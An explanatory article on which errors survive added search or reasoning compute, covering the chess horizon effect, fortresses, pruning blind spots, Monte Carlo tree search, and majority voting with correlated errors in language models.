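# Which errors persist however much search or reasoning an AI system is given

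## What is extra search, and what does it mean for an error to survive it?

A chess program usually plays better with ten seconds per move than with one. Many language models likewise answer hard questions better when they first write out a long stretch of reasoning. The *search budget* is the computation used for one such decision or answer. Its units are depth in moves for chess, positions examined for Go, and either tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) or whole sampled answers for language models. *Inference-time compute* is the general name for computation done when a system is used rather than when it is trained.

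Many errors disappear as an AI system's computation budget grows. A *persistent error* is one whose rate stays level, rises, or falls only very slowly as the budget grows through the practical range. Why an error persists depends on what the extra computation does, which is easiest to see in games because their rules are exact.

### How a game program chooses a move

The program lists its legal moves from the current position, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those. These moves form a tree, with the current position at the root and a move on every branch. One move by one player is a *ply*. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) gives an average of about 35 moves per chess position, so a tree that looks six plies ahead ends in 35⁶ positions, or about 1.8 billion.

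Hardly any of those positions end the game, so the program has to estimate which side stands better in them. It does this with an *evaluation function*, which scores a position without looking further ahead. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) gives an early example. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn lowers the score by half a point, each available move raises it by a tenth, and the opponent's total is subtracted at the end. Shannon offered the coefficients for the positional terms as rough estimates and thought that probably any chess principle has counterexamples. Many later programs learn their evaluation function from data and use it for the same purpose.

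*Minimax* carries the scores back to the root. In Shannon's worked example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so each White move is worth only the lowest of its three scores. Those lowest scores are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. In a deeper tree, minimax repeats these steps, taking the highest score on White's turns and the lowest on Black's. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this pairing of a search function with an evaluation function from a 1952 paper by Alan Turing to Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

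A method called alpha-beta pruning lets a program skip branches that cannot change the result. If the program always tries the best move first, pruning cuts the six-ply tree from 1.8 billion final positions to about 86,000 and gives the same answer. The program must still stop at some depth and guess. By stopping there, it can make a mistake called the *horizon effect*, in which it misses a decisive event just beyond the last ply.

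A deeper search applies the same evaluation function to later positions, which are often easier to judge correctly. If the function misjudges those positions in the same way, the extra depth won't correct the error.

### Monte Carlo tree search

A minimax program tries every move it cannot rule out, because a move that looks harmless may lead to an attack many moves later. This works badly in Go. The programs that beat the best human players use *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which spends most of its effort on moves that have looked promising so far. Modern versions rely on a learned *policy network*, which gives each legal move a probability of being good, and a learned *value network*, which estimates who is winning. A single neural network produces both outputs in AlphaZero (DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go) and KataGo (a leading open-source Go program).

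The search proceeds in rounds called playouts. Each one starts at the root and walks down the tree, at every position taking the move c with the highest score. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the KataGo paper, gives the score as

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

where V(c) is the average value of the positions found so far beneath that move, P(c) is the policy network's probability for it, N(c) is the number of playouts that have already gone through it, and N is the total for all the moves at that position. A move therefore attracts attention if it has turned out well, or if the policy network likes it and the search has neglected it. When the walk leaves the known tree, the program adds the new position, has the value network score it, and averages that score into every position along the path. Then it starts again from the root. AlphaZero in match play finally chooses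 the move with the most playouts through it.

*Visits* measure how much the program has searched by counting the positions it examines before it moves. In KataGo, the count includes positions reused from the previous turn, according to the sample configuration file *gtp_example.cfg*. If 50 positions from the previous turn's search tree still apply, a limit of 200 visits allows 150 new ones.

MCTS and minimax handle evaluation errors differently. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80 thousand chess positions a second, against 70 million for the conventional engine Stockfish, and lost none of their 100 games. The paper attributes this partly to MCTS averaging over many evaluations, so that the network's errors tend to cancel, while minimax passes the biggest error up to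 the root. It offers this as a reason why combining MCTS with a neural network may work, but does not test it separately. Errors also have to differ from one position to the next in order to cancel. A *shared error*, which repeats across all the positions the search compares, does not average out, and comparing those positions does not reveal it.

### Three ways to give a language model more compute

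The most direct way to give a model more search is to let it write a longer chain of thought. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write such a chain before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented an early one, o1, and showed that its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, rose steadily with thinking time plotted on a logarithmic scale. Users of current models can often set the amount of thinking. Anthropic's *Effort*, the documentation for this control, lists five levels for Claude Fable 5.2, from "low" to "max". Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that in programming work, a higher level also makes the model read more files and do more checking, so some of the extra effort goes into gathering new information.

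Another way is to sample many answers to the same question and take the most common one. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one answer per problem and 83% when the most common of 64 answers was used.

The remaining way is search guided by a *verifier*, which is anything that accepts, rejects or ranks candidate answers, such as a proof checker, a set of tests, a vote or another model. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) distinguishes learned verifiers that score a complete solution from those that score each step. If the verifier scores complete solutions, a program can generate many and keep the best; o1 reached 93% on the same exam when a learned scorer re-ranked 1,000 samples. If it scores steps, the program can drop a bad line of reasoning early and extend a good one, much as MCTS does with moves, and the verifier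 takes the place of the value network. Verifiers also make mistakes, which limits how much this kind of search can help.

An error can survive one of these methods and be corrected by another. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested models on finding faulty steps in solutions to hard mathematics problems. Longer reasoning raised the score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B from about 61 to 75 out of 100. The smaller gpt-oss-20B also gained a good deal from longer reasoning, but drawing more samples in parallel had little effect on its score. The paper suggests this is because a proof has to be checked in order, and several hurried readings do not add up to a careful one.

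### The shapes of an error curve

The error rate can fall quickly as the search budget grows. If each sampled answer has a 5% chance of being right and a perfect checker picks out any right answer, the failure rate is 95% after one sample and 0.6% after a hundred.

An error rate can fall slowly as search increases. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) reports that KataGo's playing strength rises roughly with the logarithm of its visits, a measure of how much it searches per move, for weak and strong networks alike. For one network, the paper extrapolates a gain of about 834 Elo points between 1,600 and 80,000 visits, or roughly 150 for each doubling. A lead of 400 Elo points means winning about ten games in eleven.

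The line can also level off. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic advises that most of the gain in capability is already present at "high", the third of the five levels, and that "max" often adds only a little over the level below it. That is a vendor's summary without the curves behind it, but OpenAI's figures for o1 have a similar feature. On GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, a vote among 64 samples moved accuracy only from 77.3% to 78.0%, where the same vote had added nine points on AIME. (Some caution is in order with any flat line: a wrong answer key would produce one too.)

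Finally, the error rate can rise as the budget grows. When that budget is the length of a model's reasoning, this is called *inverse scaling*.

An average can hide a persistent error. A program's rating summarizes its play over many positions, so it may rise steadily with more search even if the program misjudges one type of position at every budget. To tell whether a particular error persists, one has to plot that error separately against the search budget.

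### The limit and the affordable range

Chess and Go are finite games. Shannon pointed out that every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw under best play, and that a machine could determine which by following every variation to the end of the game and working backward. Such a search would remove every error of play, however bad the evaluation function, because it would never use that function. This has been done for small endgames. Silver and colleagues describe tables that hold the best move for every chess position with six pieces or fewer, and for some with seven.

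The full game of chess is too large to search exhaustively. Shannon estimated that there are 10¹²⁰ variations from the starting position, and that a machine examining one per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to calculate its first move. A machine a billion times faster would still need more than 10⁸¹ years. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states.

Monte Carlo tree search has a similar guarantee. Its most widely used form, UCT, finds the best move given unlimited time, but in the worst case the time it needs grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reviews these known results.

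The KataGo formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a position has two moves, and the policy network gives the right one a probability of 0.001 and the other 0.999. The program also starts out rating the right move 0.2 lower on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). If those ratings hold, the search first tries the right move after about 35,000 playouts of the other. If the policy network had given the right move a probability of 0.1, the search would have tried it after about 16. Real programs add refinements that shift these numbers. In this example the search is certain to try the right move eventually, but a program that stops at 10,000 visits will not have tried it once.

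An error may persist even as search grows without bound, or it may persist only for amounts of search that are feasible in practice. Claims about persistent errors in chess and Go are always about feasible amounts of search.

### Random error and shared error

A language model has no such guarantee, even in principle. Its chain of thought stops when the model produces an answer, not when it has searched a finite tree to positions where the rules determine the result. If there is a perfect checker and the model has some chance of producing the right answer, enough samples will find it. But most questions have no perfect checker, and voting among the samples can't replace one.

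If an AI system draws 101 independent samples on a question with two possible answers, and each sample has a 60% chance of being right, about 61 will be right on average, give or take 5. A majority needs only 51, so the vote is right about 98% of the time. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves the general result that if independent voters are each right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as their number grows.

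If each sample is instead right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy. A vote of 11 samples is right about 25% of the time, a vote of 101 about 2%, and a vote of 1,001 less than once in a billion. Voting removes the mistakes at 60% because they are random scatter around the right answer. At 40%, every sample leans toward the same wrong answer, so larger votes pick that answer more reliably.

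The same holds with more than two possible answers. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that as samples accumulate, the vote settles on the model's own most probable answer, right or wrong. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) derives a rough figure for the number of samples this takes, which is 4 divided by the square of that answer's lead over the runner-up. A split of 60 to 40 needs about 100 samples and a split of 51 to 49 about 10,000, so some errors that remain at 100 samples would be corrected with more.

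A whole test can mix the two cases. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two options each, and it gets 80 of them right 60% of the time and the other 20 right 40% of the time. One sample per question scores 56% on average. Taking the majority answer from 101 samples raises the score to about 79%, and no number of samples will raise it above 80%. The overall score levels off, but with 101 samples the error rate on the 20 questions has risen from 60% to 98%.

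Real samples are not fully independent. They share a network, training data and the wording of the question, so whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the rest. Polling different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to agree on their wrong answers, and more so when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Some of that gap may come from giving weak models an equal vote, but if the models' mistakes had been independent, the wrong votes would have been spread more evenly across the wrong options.

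## Does searching deeper cure the horizon effect in chess?

*Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) introduced the term "horizon effect" when chess programs searched about five plies. *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974), a doctoral thesis that grew out of the paper, distinguishes two kinds of horizon effect.

In the *negative* horizon effect, a program that faces an unavoidable loss plays delaying moves until the loss falls beyond the last ply it searches, where it no longer affects the score. In the *positive* horizon effect, the program takes a gain too early because a better version of it lies beyond the last ply. It may also time its moves so that the search stops before the opponent can undo a gain.

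### A bishop that White cannot save

*Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) presents Berliner's main example in modern notation, which makes it easier to follow. Squares are named by column letter and row number, and "x" marks a capture. A black pawn on b5 attacks White's bishop on a4. If the bishop retreats to b3, another black pawn advances to c4 and traps it. The program searches three plies, then considers only captures.

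1. It tries 1.Bb3. Black answers 1...c4, White makes some other move, and the three plies are over. Black's next move is a capture, so the program examines it and counts the bishop as lost.
2. It tries 1.e5, a pawn move that attacks a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight. Black does better with 1...dxe5, which wins a pawn, and White retreats with 2.Bb3. The three plies are over again, but this time no capture wins the bishop. The killing move 2...c4 is not a capture, so the program never examines it.
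3. A pawn is cheaper than a bishop, so the program plays 1.e5.
4. After 1...dxe5 the bishop is still under attack. The program now finds 2.Rxd7 Nxd7 3.Bb3, which gives up a rook for a bishop and fills another three plies.

White has now given up three points on Shannon's scale, and 3...c4 still wins the bishop. Berliner had seen programs keep giving up material like this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

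A search two plies deeper would find 2...c4 and reject the pawn sacrifice. Pushing the loss of the bishop past the horizon again would take both sacrifices, which lose three points, while giving up the bishop for a pawn loses only two. Unless the position offers a delay that loses less material, the five-ply program gives up the bishop and keeps its other pieces. Richard Greenblatt's chess program already extended its preferred line by two plies for this reason. Berliner objected that two plies expose only threats that take one move to carry out, and that the problem "can not be dealt with adequately by merely shifting the horizon".

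Berliner's examples of the positive horizon effect are less dramatic. In one, White has a pawn two squares from promotion. A three-ply program pushes it at once, because Black must then give up a knight for it. That leaves White with the notoriously difficult mate with bishop and knight. If White had first made two quiet bishop moves, it would have got a new queen without allowing that trade. Berliner attributed this error as much to missing knowledge as to missing depth, since nothing in the program made it check whether the gain might be larger later.

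### What the remedies cost and miss

The captures-only stage in the example is a *quiescence search*. At the last ply, the side to move may accept the current score or try a capture. The other side then has the same choice, and this continues until neither side gains by capturing. Without this search, a one-ply program would take a protected rook with its queen and score the move as winning a rook.

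Quiescence search adds positions at the end of every line, so programs keep its list of moves short. Marsland notes that it handles forks and mating threats badly. Programmers discussed adding more kinds of move in *Horizon Effects in modern chess programs?*, a newsgroup thread started by McCracken (1995). Brian Sheppard, who worked on the Scrabble program Maven, warned that the program would spend time working out which moves to add and that the search tree might grow enormously. The defender's best reply is also often a quiet move, so a search that adds only attacking moves will overrate the attack.

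*Extensions* lengthen selected lines in the main search instead. *What is horizon effect?* (Hyatt, 2006) explains the two most common. Suppose a player's queen is trapped, but the player can keep giving check. Each check and its forced answer use up two plies, so enough of them push the loss of the queen past the horizon. A check extension deepens the search by one ply whenever a check occurs. A recapture extension does the same when one side captures and the other takes back. Both take search time from other lines, and neither applies to a quiet delaying move such as 1.e5.

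Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu introduced *singular extensions* in 1988. If one move of any type scores better than every alternative by a set margin, the program searches it more deeply, because the whole line depends on it. The program has to search the alternatives first to find such a move. If the defender has two adequate replies, it extends neither, since neither stands out. Marsland called singular extensions a first step, and in 1991 still listed the horizon effect as an unresolved defect in all programs.

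### Single cases and the whole class

By then examples were getting scarce, and McCracken found it hard to construct a meaningful position that would fool a search of 8 to 10 plies or more. McCracken's explanation matches the arithmetic above, in that the material given up to delay a loss eventually exceeds the loss itself. A bigger loss can stay hidden for longer. Marsland shows a position in which Black can place four pawns, one after another, between a white bishop and the black queen. This fills eight plies and loses four points, which is still less than the queen's nine.

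Friedel's test positions from 1983 show how much the horizon effect has diminished in chess programs. In one, Black wins easily by giving up a rook, but many programs of the time gave up four pawns to save it and ended in a draw. Engines in 2020 found a forced mate within a second or two, and one running in a web browser won the position even with a thousandth of a second per move. A later version of the article, ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales*, says it is "almost impossible" to trick today's computers this way.

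The class of error survives because some delays are free. McCracken describes a player who chases a valuable enemy piece around the board for several moves while the opponent's slow attack slips past the last ply. No material changes hands, so no growing bill gives the delay away. Since every search has to stop somewhere, no depth rules this out. (A fortress is a different case, because there no decisive event lies at any depth.)

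Sheppard replied that such errors did occur in play, particularly against people strong enough to steer the game toward them. He also pointed out that minimax tends to pick moves whose scores are too high. Suppose 35 moves are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of half a pawn. The top-scoring move then looks about a full pawn better than it is. Rare misjudgments in the tree therefore affect the choice of move more often than their rarity would suggest.

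Programmers disagreed about how much to rely on depth. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizon Effect* page quotes a 1998 exchange in which one of them advised "just get faster". Amir Ban answered that exposure to horizon effects usually limited a program's strength more than its search depth did, and that searching deeper everywhere was a poor way to reduce the damage. Hyatt thought in 2006 that the effect was much less obvious at the search depths of the time but was still there.

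### How much strength an extra ply buys

Berliner's thesis took the lack of progress between 1968 and 1973 as a sign that the standard design was near its limit. His own program, CAPS-II, followed fewer moves to a depth of about ten plies, but he reported that it did not play good chess. Programs that searched broadly and deeply did better than he expected. In a playoff for the 1980 world computer championship, Belle, which used special hardware for speed, convincingly beat Chaos, one of the last programs to examine only selected moves. Marsland calls this perhaps the best evidence up to then that depth more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge. Belle reached a US master rating in 1983.

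Ken Thompson, one of Belle's two builders, measured how search depth affects playing strength in 1982 by playing copies of the program against each other at different depths. An extra ply added roughly 200 rating points, or a score of about 76% against the shallower copy, but the gain was smaller at deeper settings. Ernst Heinz later ran self-play matches with thousands of games, enough to separate small differences from luck, and also found diminishing returns.

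In self-play, though, both copies use the same evaluation function, so if it misjudges a type of position, neither copy is likely to exploit the other's mistake. These matches therefore measure how much depth helps against an opponent that misjudges the same positions.

In a recent forum match, *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, Stockfish 18 had 9 seconds for a whole game, plus a tenth of a second per move. Houdini 6, an older engine without a neural network, had a hundred times as long on the same processor. Stockfish won by 65.5 to 34.5, a lead of about 110 rating points, give or take 50. Stockfish's better evaluation and choice of lines outweighed more than six doublings of time, though the match doesn't show how much each contributed.

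### When the program skips the right move

Engines must choose which lines to search because searching every line to full depth takes too much computation. Even in the best case, each extra ply multiplies the work of alpha-beta search by about six, so a complete 40-ply search would have to score about 10³¹ final positions. Engines report depths of 40 after searching a few billion positions because they skip most lines or search them to less than the reported depth.

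*Null-move pruning* is one such shortcut. The program skips the turn of the side to move, then searches the opponent's replies to a reduced depth. If the side that passed still stands so well that the opponent would have avoided the position, the program drops the branch. The method rests on the assumption that some real move is at least as good as passing.

Null-move pruning assumes that a player's best move is at least as good as passing. This is false in *zugzwang*, a position where any move makes things worse. Searching deeper after the pass does not help, because it only confirms that passing would have been fine. The error comes from the pruning rule, and it goes away only where the program stops using the rule or checks it with real moves. Many programs switch the rule off when a side has only its king and pawns, since zugzwang is common there.

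With *late move reductions*, the program sorts the moves by how promising they look and searches those near the end of the list less deeply. A winning sacrifice tends to land near the end because it loses material at first. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022), in *Chess AI*, explain that Stockfish stops applying its pruning rules beyond certain depths and that the reductions stop mattering at infinite depth, so with unlimited time it would find the best line. In practice, these shortcuts delay the right answer, sometimes for a long time.

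### Plaskett's puzzle

Maharaj and colleagues tested this on a famous problem that Gijs van Breukelen composed in 1970. The English grandmaster Jim Plaskett showed it to players at a Brussels tournament in 1987, where only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White starts five points behind on Shannon's scale. The solution begins 1.Nf6+ Kg7 2.Nh5+ Kg6 3.Bc2+ Kxh5 4.d8Q, which sacrifices a knight to promote a pawn. In the main line, White then sacrifices the new queen too and forces mate with little more than a bishop. In the original position, Black can avoid the mate but still loses. Moving one black knight fixes this flaw.

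In the original position, Stockfish 14 at nominal depth 30 rated Black more than three pawns ahead and did not include 1.Nf6+ among its top five moves. At depth 39 it put 1.Nf6+ first and rated White more than five pawns ahead. In the repaired version the mate is 29 plies deep, but Stockfish found it only at a nominal depth of about 40. According to the paper, this was probably because 3.Bc2+ came late in the move list and so was searched less deeply. On one desktop-class processor, Stockfish took 77 seconds to reach the wrong answer at depth 30, 18 minutes to reach the right one at depth 39, and 24 minutes to find the mate in the repaired version, according to *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021), a preprint of the same study.

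Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero, had not found the mate after searching 60 million positions. By the paper's estimate, that was 34 times the computation Stockfish received, adjusted for how fast each engine runs in tournaments. Leela's policy network gave the correct first move, 1.Nf6+, a probability of 7.4%, which is not especially low. But the line looks lost until the whole mating sequence has been searched, so 92% of the search went to another move and only 0.36%, or about 216,000 positions, went to 1.Nf6+. When the researchers played 1.Nf6+ for it, Leela found the mate after about 5.5 million positions, compared with roughly 500 million for Stockfish. If 1.Nf6+ had kept its 0.36% share, Leela would have needed to search about 1.5 billion positions in total to search 5.5 million after that move.

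Null-move pruning may also play a part. In the forum thread *Plaskett's Chess Puzzle Solved in ~15 minutes*, MikeGL (2018) quotes another user's report that two engines did better on the puzzle with null-move pruning switched off, because many of the lines contain zugzwang. Hardware also matters. In the same thread, MikeB (2020) ran a Stockfish derivative that chose 1.Nf6+ in under half a minute but took 15 minutes and 109 billion positions to report a forced mate.

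### Current engines

Stronger engines have not steadily improved at finding long forced mates. In about September 2026, Uski's forum test *Mate solving test SF19, SF18 and SF11* gave several engines ten seconds on each of 600 positions with forced mates 16 to 126 moves long. Stockfish 11 found 288 of the mates, version 18 found 268 and version 19 found 243. Another engine, Huntsman, found 443, so ten seconds was enough to find many of the mates that Stockfish missed.

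One forum user suggested that the neural-network evaluation introduced in Stockfish 12 makes the engine worse at pure mate-finding. Maharaj and colleagues say this evaluation runs at about half the speed of the old one, which could explain the effect. Changes in pruning could also explain it, and nobody in the thread tested the two possible causes separately. An engine can also play the winning move without having found the mate, so finding fewer mates need not mean losing more games.

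*Diversifying AI* (2023) describes Crystal, a Stockfish derivative that Joseph Ellis built partly to reduce blind spots caused by overly aggressive pruning. Searching longer does not always overcome such blind spots in a practical amount of time. In *Stockfish TI is coming* (2025), a user found that the newest Stockfish was generally better at solving positions than version 17.1, but posted a classic study as an exception. After nearly 12 minutes and 3.5 billion positions, at a nominal depth of 85, the engine still scored the study as a draw.

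## Why do chess engines misjudge fortresses at almost any depth?

A *fortress* is a position where the side with less material has an unbreakable defence, so the game is a draw with correct play. Usually the pawns are locked and the defender shuffles one piece back and forth. Engines often rate such positions as easy wins for the side with more material. A deeper search can correct horizon-effect errors by finding what lay beyond the shallower search, but a fortress has no decisive event to find.

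*Diversifying AI*, which tested engines on positions of this kind, includes a very simple one. White has a king on b5, a bishop on f7 and pawns on e4, f5 and g6. Black has a king on f8 and pawns on e5, f6 and g7. The pawns block each other. White's bishop can never attack the black pawns, because it moves only on light squares and they all stand on dark ones. White's king can attack them, but each has a defender. Black draws by moving the king from f8 to e7 and back. An evaluation function that counts material puts White three points ahead on Shannon's scale. In another version of the position, White has eight more bishops, all on light squares, and is 27 points ahead, but the game is still a draw.

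### Taking the queen

*Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) discusses a position from an endgame manual by grandmaster Mark Dvoretsky. A white knight on a4 can capture Black's queen on b6, and the leading programs of the time all played that move.

1. After 1.Nxb6 cxb6, White has a queen against a bishop. Black now wants to push a pawn from h5 to h4, which would close the position and draw.
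2. White tries to prevent this with 2.h4. Black takes the pawn, 2...gxh4, and White brings the queen to d2.
3. Black gives the pawn back with 3...h3 4.gxh3 and then plays 4...h4. White's queen has no way in.

Rybka, then one of the strongest chess programs, rated White 6.74 to 6.80 pawns ahead in the final position at every depth from 2 to 20 plies.

White could have won by not taking Black's queen. In Dvoretsky's plan, White moves the queen to d2, the king to a4, and the knight through b2, d3 and c1 to b3. All three then attack the black pawn on a5 and win it. The plan takes seven white moves, or 13 plies counting Black's replies, so a search could reach the end of it. But winning a pawn scores much less than winning a queen for a knight. To choose correctly, a program would need to detect that taking the queen does not lead to a win.

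### Why the wrong score reaches the root

If every position at the end of the search scores between 6.74 and 6.80, minimax gives the root a score in that range too, whether the search is 2 plies deep or 50. The averaging in Monte Carlo tree search also stays within that range, so neither method can correct an error that all the scores share.

The score can change only where the rules of chess, not the evaluation function, decide the result. In a fortress, that mostly means two drawing rules. The first lets a player claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time. It has little effect on minimax here, because a draw scores 0 and White can get 6.7 by moving the queen to a new square. The second is the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after 100 plies without a capture or a pawn move. White can't avoid this draw with queen moves alone, but any capture or pawn move restarts the count.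 One spare pawn move can delay the draw to almost 200 plies away, and two can delay it to almost 300.

Even if each side had only five legal moves, alpha-beta search in its best case would have to score about 5⁵⁰ (10³⁵) positions at ply 100. Real engines can score far fewer in simple fortresses, because they store the scores of positions they have already searched and a locked board allows comparatively few different positions. But each extra mobile piece multiplies the number of positions.

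### The Penrose position

In 2017 the physicist Roger Penrose proposed a chess position to study how human thinking differs from a computer's. White has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a king on a6, a queen on a5, rooks on a4 and b5, bishops on e5, f4 and g3, and pawns on a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5. Black is 29 points ahead in material.

Black's queen and rooks cannot move because Black's own pieces surround them. The three bishops all move on dark squares, while White's pawns stand on light ones. White draws by keeping the king on light squares, where the bishops can't check it. Any other move loses, including capturing either rook, which frees Black's trapped pieces.

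An engine can rate White as hopelessly lost here and still defend perfectly. It only has to find that capturing a rook is worse than moving the king, which a fairly short search can show. It picks the move with the least bad score each turn and draws the game, though its estimate of the result is wrong throughout.

The wrong estimate leads to bad moves when the engine has to choose whether to enter a fortress, as in the queen capture. A defending engine may also miss a sacrifice that would reach a fortress. As the fifty-move limit approaches, an engine with more material will give away a pawn to restart the count, because this keeps its score at, say, 5, while a draw is worth 0. *Diversifying AI* recounts a 2008 game in which the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura closed the position against Rybka and offered sacrifices until the program overreached and lost.

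*Diversifying AI* also reports how a web version of Stockfish, running below full strength, rated variations of Penrose's position. It correctly rated the position a draw when Black had one bishop, but not when Black had two. The paper suggests that engines misjudge positions once the material advantage passes some threshold. But Stockfish was also right when Black had one bishop and three extra pawns, which is the same amount of material as two bishops. This result fits better with an explanation based on how many lines the search must exhaust before a drawing rule applies. Stockfish was wrong again when Black had a fourth extra pawn, and these are single observations, so neither explanation is secure.

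### A high score that stops rising

Guid (2010), in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, searched more than 40,000 positions from world championship games to every depth from 2 to 12 plies. In positions where White was at least two pawns ahead at depth 12, the average score rose from 2.64 at depth 3 to 3.68 at depth 12 for the program Crafty, and from 2.49 to 3.75 for Rybka. Where White was ahead by less than a pawn, both programs' averages barely changed.

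Guid argues that a useful evaluation function has to score positions higher as they get closer to a win, because otherwise the program would keep its advantage without ever using it. A deeper search from a won position reaches more of those better positions, so the score rises. Some of the measured rise is a selection effect, because Guid grouped positions by their score at depth 12, which left out those that had fallen below two pawns by then.

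A fortress offers no such progress, so its score should stay high and flat. Guid and Bratko tested this on 12 of Dvoretsky's fortresses, using the leading programs Rybka and Houdini at depths from 2 to 20 plies. In all 12 positions, both programs' scores became practically constant from some depth on, though Houdini's still varied slightly. In one elementary fortress, Rybka's five best moves also had almost the same score from 9 plies on. Guid and Bratko later repeated the experiment with Stockfish 8 in *Influence of Search Depth on Position Evaluation* (2017).

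The 2012 test did not include a matching set of won positions, so it can't measure how often won positions are mistaken for fortresses, but the same paper shows that such false alarms happen. A 2006 version of Rybka gave the score 4.92 to every winning position with king and rook against king, unless its search found a checkmate. The ending is an easy win, but with a 10-ply search the program failed to deliver mate within the fifty-move limit in 19 of 100 games. With a 2-ply search, its scores rose as the game went on, and it won all 100. Later versions corrected this.

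An engine's score can also stay flat when a winning breakthrough exists. In another of Dvoretsky's positions, White seems unable to get past Black's barrier but wins by giving up two of its last three pawns, starting with 1.g4. Rybka did not recommend the move even at 30 plies. Rybka normally uses alpha-beta pruning, so it doesn't calculate exact scores for the moves it rejects. When Guid and Bratko made it calculate every move's exact score, 1.g4 ranked first at 17 plies.

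Its score had been climbing since the shallowest depths, although it was still lower than the others. They therefore recommend that when the top score levels off, the user should have the program score every move and look for one whose score is rising. Scoring every move to depth 12 took under ten seconds on an ordinary computer of the time.

Engines can solve some blocked positions by brute force, but only after a long search. In *Stockfish finds some old vey hard positions*, Vinvin ran a 2014 version of Stockfish on an endgame between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. White's best move is a quiet knight retreat that lets Black take a pawn with check. Stockfish chose it after searching 144 billion positions over 3 hours and 40 minutes. A 2017 version on a faster machine still took about three hours.

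### What more time buys

*Diversifying AI* gives error rates for several engines at two search budgets. Stockfish and Crystal, the derivative built to reduce blind spots, had 2 or 20 minutes per move, and AlphaZero ran 1 million or 100 million playouts. The Penrose set has 53 positions, mostly fortresses and other blocked positions, with a few that one side can win. To get a position right, an engine has to rate it within a quarter of a point of the true result, where a loss counts 0, a draw ½ and a win 1. The Hard Talkchess set has 200 puzzles that computer-chess enthusiasts collected because engines found them difficult.

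| Engine | Penrose set, errors with less and more search | Hard Talkchess set, errors with less and more search |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 69.6% → 67.8% | 43.3% → 26.1% |
| Stockfish 15 | 57.7% → 43.4% | 20.4% → 12.4% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 45.5% → 41.5% | 18.5% → 12.4% |
| AlphaZero | 59.1% → 54.7% | 67.6% → 34.0% |

Giving Stockfish 8 ten times as much time removed about 40% of its errors on the general puzzles but under 3% on the Penrose set, or about one position. A hundred times as much search halved AlphaZero's errors on the general puzzles but removed only 7% on the Penrose set. The extra time helped Stockfish 15 more, removing a quarter of its errors on the Penrose set. Stockfish 15 also did better in 2 minutes than Stockfish 8 did in 20, so changes to the program helped more than a tenfold increase in time.

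Guid and Bratko thought Monte Carlo tree search might detect fortresses. AlphaZero's results offer little support for that, although it relies on its network's estimate instead of playing simulated games to the end, as many earlier Monte Carlo programs did.

The Penrose set is mostly variations on a few patterns, many of them composed to trick computers, so these figures don't show how often engines misjudge fortresses in ordinary games. The figures also date from 2023, and Stockfish has had several releases since version 15 and may do better now. A claim that engines cannot judge a particular fortress is hard to interpret without the engine's version and search budget.

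Leela Chess Zero also misjudges fortresses. *Diversifying AI* describes a 2021 study by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson in which even the best of several Leela networks failed on some fortresses after a million playouts. In some cases the search had hardly explored the right move, and in others it found the move but misjudged the position, much like an engine that defends Penrose's position but scores it wrongly.

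### Putting the knowledge into the program

Tables of solved endgames, called *endgame tablebases*, eliminate the error in the positions they cover. Complete tables now exist only for positions with up to seven pieces, so they don't include the simple bishop fortress above, which has nine, or Penrose's position, which has 17.

For larger positions, programmers have proposed detection rules. In *Endgame fortress handling*, Tsvetkov suggests calling an endgame a draw if one side is more than three pawns ahead and its score has risen by no more than half a pawn over the last ten moves. Tsvetkov limits the rule to positions with few pieces left, because in the middlegame a pawn advance that the search has not found may still break through.

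H. G. Muller objected in the same thread that ten moves is far too long to wait. Many fortresses have features that an evaluation function could recognize without any search, such as a trapped king or a long chain of interlocked pawns. Recognizing these features matters most when the fortress lies at the end of a line that starts in the middlegame. A user in the thread *Funny fortress position* pointed out that search-based detection is not much help in that case. The program would need a second deep search from each of the millions of positions where the first one stops. Tsvetkov argued against recognizing fortresses by their features because there are too many types to describe.

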